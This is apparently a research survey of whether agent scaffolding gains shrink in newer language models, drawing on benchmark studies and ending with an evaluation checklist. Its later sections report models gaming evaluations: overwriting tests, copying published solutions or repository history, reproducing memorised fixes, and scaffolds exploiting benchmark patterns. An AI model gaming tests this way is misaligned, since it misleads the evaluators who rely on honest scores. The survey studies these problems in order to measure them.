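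The analyst also has to decide whether both models use the same richer scaffold. A scaffold written for the old model will probably help the new model less, because some of its instructions correct faults that the new model doesn't have. A scaffold written for the new model might still add as much as the old scaffold did for the old model. Using the same scaffold for both models tests whether the new model still needs the old engineering. To test whether engineering in general is losing its value, the analyst can build a separate scaffold for each model, with equal effort.

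Two models are also too few to reveal a gain that first rises and then falls. A very weak model may be unable to use a scaffold, while a very strong one may have nothing left to gain. The best test would run at least three successive models from one family.

### Narrowing spreads on SWE-bench Verified

In published SWE-bench Verified scores, scaffolding gains appear to shrink in newer models. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points. The spread also falls in logits, from 0.83 to 0.24, so the limited room for improvement near 100% does not fully explain the decrease.

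The size of the decline depends on which scores the analyst includes. Including the top Opus score of 80.9% from the collection by Guo and colleagues widens the newer spread to 0.44 logits. The same collection gives a spread of 0.45 logits for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Opus model. With these figures, the spread nearly halved between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet and then stopped shrinking. The spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also be wider. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which that model scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more, a difference of 1.2 logits.

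The newer range combines two Opus releases, so the spread for either one alone may be narrower. Some of the older spread may also come from differences between models, because Anthropic released two different models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Scaffolds have probably become more alike as teams copied what worked, which would narrow the spread even if models needed scaffolds as much as before.

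The benchmark's faults make the decline look steeper. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500. Measured on the remaining 418 tasks, the spread falls only from 0.98 logits in the older models to 0.61 in the newer ones. With the 80.9% score included, the newer spread is about 1.4 logits, which is larger than the older one. The assumption that no system could pass the 82 is extreme, because a model that saw a problem in training could pass a faulty test by reproducing the original fix. But the calculation shows how much a conclusion in logits depends on the highest possible score.

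### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether models had longer time horizons in their developers' own scaffolds than in METR's general-purpose ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, having already measured it in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex, having already measured it in the more elaborate Triframe.

Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

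METR checked whether its setup had held the commercial scaffolds back. It read the runs where those scaffolds did much worse than its own, and corrected the scores where a stray space or line break had made a right answer count as wrong. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. Claude Code's score had not clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

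Some failures came from using interactive products without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished its to-do list, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that extra prompting not to give up early could moderately improve the results, and that GPT-5-Codex might suit Codex better than GPT-5 did.

This is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little to these two models when the baseline already works well. It is weak evidence that the gain has shrunk, because METR also saw no major improvement when it tried Claude Code with older models, first Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later Opus 4. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with the stronger of its own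 two scaffolds for that model. Claude Code and Codex would probably have looked better against the weaker one.

### A prediction of shrinkage on GAIA

Starace tested whether scaffolding gains shrink in newer models, and published his predictions before collecting the data. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, using 53 questions from level 1 and 86 harder ones from level 2. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed the progress. The third required the model to write a complete plan before using any tools.

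He predicted that the strongest models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds. The table gives those gaps in points, leaving out runs that a fault in Anthropic's programming interface had interrupted:

| Model | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
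| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the three Claude models, the gap between scaffolds shrank with capability on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A regression over both difficulty levels confirmed that the scaffolds' effects differed between models, but Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than most of the other models. Starace therefore rejected his prediction that the gap would be smaller in more capable models.

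Opus's 28-point gap depends on how Starace treated the interrupted runs, which made up about 18% of its level 2 attempts with the planner, actor and rater. When he counted them as failures, the gap fell to 14 points, below Haiku's 20. If they had instead succeeded 56% of the time, as Opus did in the ReAct loop, the gap would have been about 24 points. So the true figure is probably closer to 28 than to 14, but it isn't clear that Opus gained more than Haiku.

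The scaffolds also differed in their tools: the ReAct loop used a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds used a text editor and a search tool, often the provider's own. Opus may therefore have gained more from better search than from planning. Extra compute is a less likely explanation because, averaged over the models at level 2, the ReAct loop made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6 to 9 for the structured scaffolds, and generated more tokens.

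All five models were current at the same time, so the study compares weaker with stronger models rather than older with newer ones. Starace also ran them with reasoning switched off. A model that can reason at length before it acts may benefit less from a separate planner, so turning reasoning on might have produced stronger evidence that scaffolding gains shrink.

### One model in several scaffolds on CORE-Bench

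CORE-Bench, the test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, offers a comparison of two successive models from one family. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in 15 tasks of the original test, dealt with 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts and added 10 new ones. The revised version has 39 tasks. They ran three models in the open scaffolds CORE-Agent and OpenCode and in each developer's own scaffold:

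| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold grew from 7.6 points with Opus 4.5 to 17.9 with Opus 4.6, which supports the view that scaffolding gains grow in newer models. Between the two models, scores rose by 17.9 points in CORE-Agent and 2.6 in Claude Code, and did not change in OpenCode. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds could have concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 or no better, depending on the scaffold.

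Each of the 39 tasks is worth 2.6 points, so the two gaps are three tasks and seven tasks. Opus 4.6 solved all seven tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed in CORE-Agent. If the models were equally good, all seven changes would favour the newer one less than 1% of the time. But this is the most striking of several possible comparisons, and it uses only one run of each task. The reasoning settings also differed between some of the cells, though both Opus models ran in CORE-Agent with reasoning off.

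GPT-5.4 had by far the largest gap, about 44 points between CORE-Agent and Codex at the same reasoning effort. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in Codex added about 10 points. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading an image worked well after the scientists' code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the 44-point gap is evidence that a scaffold can suit one developer's model badly, not that scaffolding gains grow from one generation to the next.

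Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved each task in at least one of its three scaffolds, as did GPT-5.4. A narrow spread in average scores, like the one on SWE-bench Verified, therefore doesn't rule out large differences in which tasks a model solves.

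### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with undisclosed rules, rose quickly across models released in 2026, but the highest-scoring model's result still varied with the harness. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score at its March launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

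| Step | What changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 | Newer model in one family | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Developer and model | 32.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard to Provider Adapter | Scaffold | 37.2 |

Only the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is a generational gain within a family. The step from Opus 5 to Astra also includes any lasting difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Changing Astra's harness added more points than either step, but Astra and Opus are different families, so the ratio of the harness gain to the generational gain would not be meaningful. A comparison at matched budget would also have to count the tokens Astra used in each harness.

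The best available comparison for Astra is OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites an OpenAI report in which, according to its title, two settings tripled Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores. The settings keep the model's earlier reasoning and compact the history when it grows long. With both on, Sol scored 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness, which implies a score of about 13 without them and a gain of roughly 25 points, compared with 37 for Astra. Lehmann and Vahdati describe Astra's 99.9% as the result of a simple harness that preserves the state of its reasoning, so the two gains probably come from similar changes. The comparison suggests that the gain from scaffolding grew in the newer model, although Sol and Astra played different sets of games.

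Whether scaffolding gains shrink in the newer model, Astra, depends on the baseline. Astra gains more from its scaffold than Sol does when the baseline is a loop that discards the model's reasoning. When the baseline is a simple loop that keeps the reasoning, Sol starts at 38.3, and Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati helped to develop under human direction, raises it to 100, a gain of about 62 points. Astra starts at 99.9 with that baseline, so a scaffold can add at most 0.1 points.

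### Scaffolds that models build for themselves

Lehmann and Vahdati also tested whether models could engineer scaffolds themselves. Each model wrote a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, tried it on five games, saw the scores, costs and records of play, and revised its code twice. The researchers then tested all three versions on 20 other games. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 series of scaffolds.

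The two revisions together raised the score on the 20 unseen games by an average of 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. On the five games that the models had learned from, the gain was 8.4 points. Results varied widely between series. After one revision by Sol, the score on the unseen games rose from 29 to 54 at about the same cost. In another series, Sol's revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, and the score fell from 44 to 22. Some of this variation was due to chance, since the scores from ten tests of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4 points.

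No model kept its previous version, although the rules allowed it. Choosing whichever version did best on the five development games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points, but the researchers devised that rule after seeing the results.

A better scaffold can still help a model a lot even when two revisions bring only a small gain. Scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 built for itself averaged 40 on the unseen games after both revisions, while Tycho reached 100 on all the public games with the same model and effort setting. Tycho made hundreds of model calls per game, whereas the self-built scaffolds called Opus 5 only 14 to 18 times and relied mostly on code written in advance. Astra's own scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6, a little below its 99.9% in the simple harness. In mid-2026, a good scaffold could still more than double the score of one frontier model, while Astra, the next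 record-holder, did at least as well without one.

The researchers also had some models play with scaffolds built by other models. Sol's scaffolds did not help Terra and Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models, which supports the idea that a model has to be strong enough to use a good scaffold. Scores with Claude Sonnet's scaffolds stayed near zero even when Sol was the player, so the problem there was the scaffolds.

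### A ladder of small models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, looked for a trend in scaffolding gains across four open models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. They ran each model in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required it to write files to disk, which a program then checked. Mingbird, a scaffold they had designed for small models, had the highest average score at every size.

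Whether scaffolding mattered more or less as models grew depended on how they measured it. The table uses a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the estimated change for a tenfold increase in model size:

| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Change per tenfold size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst of five scaffolds | 65 | 60 | 79 | 78 | +20 (−8 to +48) |
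| The same without mini-swe-agent | 53 | 29 | 79 | 32 | +1 (−30 to +26) |
| Mingbird's lead over goose | 52 | 25 | 48 | 26 | −20 (−49 to +10) |
| Mingbird's lead over its best rival | 46 | 25 | −6 | 7 | −59 (−84 to −25) |

The spread over all five scaffolds seems to grow because of mini-swe-agent, and the trend disappears without it. Mini-swe-agent requires a shell command in a set format in every reply, and the small models often broke that format, so its scores stayed low while the others rose. Mingbird's lead over Goose, the rival that Wang and Huang chose in advance, shows no clear trend.

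Only Mingbird's lead over its best rival has an interval that excludes zero, and it suggests strong shrinkage. But the best rival changed from goose at the smallest size to a scaffold called pi at the other three, and Mingbird had little room to improve at 4.7 billion parameters, where it averaged 97. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also came from a different family, so any rise or fall at that point could be due to size, family or both. Wang and Huang conclude that their four models can't establish the direction of the trend. A convincing trend would need scaffolds that every model can operate, tasks that the largest model can still fail, and models from a single family.

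Wang and Huang's data do show how a scaffold makes up for a weak model. On one task, the smallest model in pi issued a directory-listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until the error messages had filled its context. Mingbird blocks repeated calls and can clear the history. When Wang and Huang switched off one of Mingbird's rules against repetition, the smallest model's average fell by 41 points, and on eight tasks it no longer produced any of the required files. Models that rarely repeat themselves would benefit much less from such a rule.

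### What scaffold search fixes, and what training absorbs

Comparing models on one scaffold can favor the models it suits best. Automatically finding a good scaffold for each model would avoid this. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the scaffolds of two other models over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A full search raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 52.8% to 62.9% and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's from 34.8% to 42.7%. The stronger model gained more in both points and logits, but the difference is only two tasks out of 89. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final scoring, so both gains are probably too high.

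Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, found that such searches fail for some models. They ran nine searches on a travel-planning test, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and distances and submits a plan. Five searches raised the score by 5 to 14 points out of 100, although the smallest of these gains was within noise. Three searches on weaker models gained nothing. The scaffolds they produced could stop loops or get more plans submitted, but the plans remained poor. The ninth search, on Gemma 4 12B, changed the score only within noise. That model already submitted nearly all its plans, and most of its remaining failures were poor plans.

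This suggests that the gain from scaffolding rises and then falls as models improve. A scaffold helps most when a model can do the work but often gets stuck before delivering it. Delivering more plans helps little if the model cannot yet write a good one, and a model that always delivers has fewer failures that a scaffold can repair.

Tian and colleagues then tested whether training could take over a scaffold's work. They collected successful runs from the improved scaffolds and fine-tuned the same models on them. The table gives the gain from the improved scaffold on tasks that neither the search nor the training had used:

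| Model and test | Gain before fine-tuning | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, travel planning | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, travel planning | 11.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web navigation | 8.8 | 10 to 11 |

The travel-planning rows use the fine-tuned version that scored best in the original scaffold. For the 9B model, fine-tuning raised the score in that scaffold from 32.3 to 45.4, and the improved scaffold then added nothing. Another fine-tuned version still gained 6.2 points from the improved scaffold. This experiment is the clearest evidence that scaffolding gains shrink, and of the cause, because the older and newer models differ only in their training, and that difference is known.

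The gain did not shrink on web navigation. Most of it came from letting the model see its two most recent web pages instead of one. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can teach a model the behavior a scaffold produces, such as how it plans or when it stops, but can't replace information that only the scaffold supplies. They have one example of such information, and the fine-tuning didn't improve web navigation in either scaffold, so the conclusion needs testing on other tasks.

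### Which tasks and baselines favour each hypothesis

Scaffolding gains are most likely to shrink on short, well-defined tasks where a simple loop already gives the model the information and tools it needs. Wang and Huang summarise a study by Hu and colleagues that compared mini-swe-agent with OpenCode across ten models. More capable models gained less from a change of scaffold on software repair, but more on open-ended work in code repositories. Starace's results for the Claude models are similar, in that the gains shrank on the easier questions but not on the harder ones.

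Scaffolding gains are most likely to grow in newer models when the baseline leaves out something a strong model could use, such as its own earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. They can also grow when the older model is too weak to operate the scaffold. The baseline may matter even more than the task, because Astra's results fit either hypothesis depending on whether the simple loop keeps the model's reasoning.

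A theoretical result by Gai and colleagues, which Wang and Huang also summarise, suggests how both patterns can be true. A scaffold can combine many model calls to compute something a single call cannot, and this advantage disappears when the model is larger, the task is easier or the model reasons for longer. The gain from a scaffold should therefore shrink on a fixed set of tasks as models improve. But evaluators keep replacing solved tests with harder ones, so the gain measured on current tests may stay the same or grow. Analysts therefore need the old tasks to test whether new models need less scaffolding, and new tasks to measure how much a scaffold adds at the limit of current ability.

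METR's results are the best guide for general-purpose coding scaffolds. They suggest that the gain over a good simple loop was already small in 2025 and has remained small. For long or unfamiliar tasks, the evidence does not support assuming that the gain will shrink. None of these studies reports scores for three successive releases of one model family in the same two scaffolds at a matched budget, so there is no reliable estimate of how fast scaffolding gains change between model generations.

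## Checking that a measured gain is real

*Task-CoEvolve* improved and scored its scaffolds on the same 89 tasks, so part of the gain may exist only on those tasks. Gains between model generations can also be false, for instance when the newer model was trained on the test problems. The table lists common errors and the direction in which each usually biases the measurement.

| Problem | Scaffolding gain | Generational gain |
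|---|---|---|
| Engineers tuned the new scaffold on the test tasks | Too large | Too small in that scaffold, if they tuned it with the old model |
| The scaffold contains answers or benchmark-specific rules | Too large | Too small in that scaffold |
| The team reports the best of many tries | Too large if only the new scaffold had them | Too large if only the new model had them |
| Test problems were in the training data | Usually too small | Too large if the new model saw more of them |
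| The grader makes mistakes on all systems alike | Too small | Too small |
| The developer trained the new model in its own scaffold | Too large for that scaffold | Too large in that scaffold, too small in others |
| Crashes count as failures | Too small if the new scaffold crashes more | Too small if the new model crashes more |
| Cheating counts as success | Too large if the new scaffold makes it easier | Too large if the new model cheats more |

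Some errors push the two measured gains in opposite directions. For example, a model that has memorized the fix for a bug can produce it in any scaffold, so a better scaffold improves its score less. If only the newer model has memorized the fix, the measured gain between generations is too large.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test tasks

Most of the evidence on tuning comes from automated scaffold search, or *harness evolution*. A coding agent reads the scores and transcripts of earlier scaffolds, writes a changed version, tests it and repeats. Engineers who tune a scaffold by hand follow the same steps more slowly and can make the same errors.

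In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code run such searches, typically testing about 60 scaffolds in each. On Terminal-Bench 2, they used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to report results, arguing that this is standard practice and that holding some tasks back would weaken the search. They did check the winning code for text copied from particular tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their scaffold solved 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for the next best on the leaderboard.

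Choosing the best of many tries could produce a lead of 2.1 points by itself. If 60 scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the true value on average. Scoring the winner again on *held-out* tasks, which played no part in building or choosing it, corrects for this. Lee and colleagues did this for text classification. Their best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks, and the scaffold they selected scored 48.6% on the test set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but some of the drop probably comes from selection. The scaffold still beat the best hand-designed rival by 7.7 points on the test set, so a large part of its gain was real.

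On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a scaffold search produced no consistent gain on a separate set of test tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose among the resulting scaffolds, and tested the chosen scaffold on the remaining 34. The score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points. But the search also did worse than repeated sampling at a matched budget, even on the tasks used for the search.

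Leaked examples are a more direct form of the same problem. If a scaffold's example library or notes contain solved test problems, the model can copy the answers. Lee and colleagues gave models a library of more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems, so they removed problems that matched the test questions and then inspected what the search returned.

### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from a scaffold search into three parts. They start with the original scaffold h₀ and the improved scaffold h₁, then build two more versions. One is h₀ with enough extra attempts to match h₁'s inference compute. The other is h₁ with its benchmark-specific shortcuts switched off. An AI agent proposes how to match the compute and which shortcuts to remove, and a person reviews both decisions. The three parts are

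test-time scaling = S(h₀ with extra compute) − S(h₀)

overfitting = S(h₁) − S(h₁ without shortcuts)

remainder = S(h₁ without shortcuts) − S(h₀ with extra compute)

They add up to the total gain, S(h₁) − S(h₀). *Test-time scaling* is another name for using more inference compute.

One search produced a scaffold for the small model Qwen3-4B that solved 13 more tasks than the original on a set of 48 from SWE-bench Verified. One of its rules warned the agent when a patch added 12 or more lines, because successful patches on the search tasks had been short. With this rule switched off, the scaffold solved about 3 fewer tasks. The new scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and the original solved about 3 more tasks when given similar compute. The remaining 7 came from more general improvements, such as a message telling the agent that its edit had not changed any file.

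Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 16 of them using Meta-Harness. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%. These averages hide large differences between benchmarks, which the next table shows by averaging the published shares for each one:

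| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household jobs) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% is high mainly because 13 of the 21 combinations used ALFWorld or LiveMath. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44%. The overall figure does not mean that half of a coding scaffold's gain is overfitting.

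ALFWorld and LiveMath also show that held-out tasks are not a complete safeguard. For the smallest model on ALFWorld, the search produced a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the model. The program completed every search game and 93.3% of the held-out games. Most of the held-out games involved types of job missing from the search set, but the simulator's objects and rules were the same. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the program, and Ding and colleagues suspect that it had learned about the benchmark in training. A scaffold can therefore contain its author's knowledge of the test even if the model inside the scaffold has none.

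On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option meaning that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was correct on all 21, and all three search methods learned to favour it. It was also correct on all 53 test questions that included it. With its improved scaffold, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 31% of the other test questions.

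Ding and colleagues count a gain as "overfitting" if it depends on a pattern in the benchmark. This includes rules that would sometimes work elsewhere, such as using a fridge to cool food, so another reviewer might arrive at a different share. They call their figure a lower bound because the review can miss shortcuts. "Test-time scaling" can be a real benefit to users willing to pay for the extra compute, but it is not evidence of a better design.

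The remainder is only an upper limit on general improvement. For two models on SWE-bench Verified, it accounted for the whole gain, yet on held-out tasks both models did worse with the chosen scaffold than with the original. Luck in choosing the best scaffold may explain this, because the method doesn't separate out luck and would count it in the remainder.

Outside ALFWorld, held-out gains were smaller than search gains in 13 of 15 comparisons, and less than half as large in 8. Across all the benchmarks, the improved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks in five combinations.

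Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the Meta-Harness scaffolds by their scores on a separate validation set instead of on the search tasks. This raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in 6. A validation set helps but does not reliably prevent overfitting.

### Why Self-Harness looks more favourable

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports held-out gains of between 1.5 and 36.7 points in all nine combinations of three open models and three benchmarks. The models (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5) each revised their own scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, a test of jobs that involve several applications.

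However, the held-out tasks also helped to decide which changes to keep. The search accepted a change only if it raised the score on either the search tasks or the held-out tasks and lowered neither. A decline on the held-out tasks was therefore very unlikely, and nine gains out of nine shows little more than that the rule worked. The models never saw transcripts from these tasks, so they could not write the answers into their scaffolds, but a change could still pass because of a lucky run. The held-out set in this study was used as a validation set, like Ding and colleagues', rather than as an untouched test set.

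Luck could plausibly explain the smallest gain but not the largest. GLM-5's 1.5-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts. On AppWorld, its held-out score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% over 180 attempts, far too large a change to come from selection alone.

The studies also had different starting points and controls. *Self-Harness* began with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools, a weak baseline that left many simple faults to fix. Several of the changes it kept seem generally useful, such as creating the required output file early and not repeating a failed command unchanged. It kept the budget the same but compared the final scaffold only with the original, not with a control that used any leftover budget for more attempts. It also did not measure how much of the gain would disappear without the benchmark-specific rules.

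*Self-Harness* is good evidence that a model can repair a bare scaffold for a particular benchmark. Scoring the final scaffolds once on a third set of tasks would give a better estimate of how much they help on new tasks.

### Remembered answers and broken graders

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for *contamination*, meaning that a model saw the test problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. One example is GPT-5.2's output of a fix that makes a login function stop early when the username or password is missing.

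GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Earlier leading models probably solved some of the same tasks, but contamination could still account for a large part of a gain that small. Testing both models on private tasks, or on tasks written after both finished training, would show how much of the gain remains.

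The same audit found two main faults in the tests for 138 problems that models often failed. For 35.5% of these problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and for 18.8% they checked for features that the task had not requested. Such tests reject correct solutions. If a grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for every system, then

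measured gain = (1 − r − a) × true gain

With r at 20% and a at 10%, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7. The scaffolding gain and the generational gain shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio changes if the error rates differ between systems, for instance if only the newer model can reproduce from its training data the function name that the tests require.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review using AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted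 review.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the public set, or about 587 tasks. The agent-assisted review identified 200 tasks as broken, leaving 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions may explain those passes. An analyst should therefore compare both gains on the sound tasks alone, rather than subtracting 30% from each score.

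An evaluator can also test the grader by giving it submissions whose quality is known. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues did this with their trade-data benchmark, whose original grader could not distinguish invented records from correct ones. It also gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty submission with a tidy log.

### Models trained in one vendor's scaffold

If a developer trains its new model in its own scaffold, comparing models in that scaffold can exaggerate the new model's progress, and comparing them in another scaffold can understate it. The direction of the error is hard to predict for a particular model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five models improve the scaffolds of other agents, with each model working both in its developer's own scaffold and in OpenCode. The paper measured the gain as a share of the distance between the starting score and a perfect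 score.

On OfficeQA, one of the four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 49% of the possible gain in Codex and 29% in OpenCode. But Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code on all four tasks, although one of the differences was within the noise. This is another reason to check a locked-scaffold result with native runs of both generations.

### Crashes and cheating

Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the test machine crashed or the model provider's service timed out. This rule penalises the system that crashes more often. Suppose two scaffolds both solve 60% of tasks when their runs finish, but one loses 10% of its runs to crashes. Its score falls to 54%, and the other scaffold appears 6 points better. Leaving out the crashed runs favours the system that crashes more often if runs on difficult tasks are more likely to crash. In Starace's GAIA experiment, the choice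 between these rules changed one model's gap between scaffolds from 28 to 14 points. Evaluators should report the crash rate for every combination of model and scaffold, and calculate the gain with and without the crashed runs.

Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, partly because outside software had changed and some resource limits were wrong. Comparing an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1 would count the effect of these repairs as model progress.

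Cheating can create a larger error. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which found that models had looked up published solutions or overwritten the tests in 16 of 464 successful runs. It also cites DeepSWE, which found that 18 to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from finding the solution in the code repository's history. For a model that scores 50%, that would be 9 to 12.5 points, more than many reported scaffolding gains.

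Some of this is preventable. Laguna's developers found the same kind of leak in benchmarks they used, and removed the history from the affected tasks before scoring (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). They then checked every run with a judge model, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant cheating.

The scoring rule can also determine how large a generational gain appears. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, about the same as the ratio between GPT-5's time horizon and GPT-4's. The two higher estimates are also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

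Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Evaluators should choose one rule before the runs, apply it to both model generations, and also report the result under the other rule.

### A checklist

1. Set aside held-out tasks before tuning starts, and score the final system on them once. *HarnessOpt-Bench* enforces this by keeping the test tasks on a separate server until the optimiser has named its final scaffold. It then runs every test task three times and treats differences smaller than the measured noise as unresolved.

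2. Repeat the comparison on a second benchmark and with a second model. Lee and colleagues tried their text-classification scaffold on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best rival. Their mathematics scaffold added 3.0 points for the model used in the search and between 1.6 and 8.7 points for four others, compared with using no example library. For a generational gain, the second benchmark should have tasks that neither model could have seen in training.

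3. Read transcripts from both systems, starting with tasks that only one of them solved. Reviewers should look for copied solutions, altered tests, crashes and correct answers that the grader rejected. They also need to read the scaffold's code and prompts, since a rule like the one on LiveMath may be easier to spot there than in a transcript.

4. Remove the new scaffold's components one at a time and run the tests again. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, letting the agent revise its memory added 4.8 points, and letting it revise its skills and tools as well added another 12.3. If most of a gain disappears with one benchmark-specific rule, it probably won't carry over to other work.

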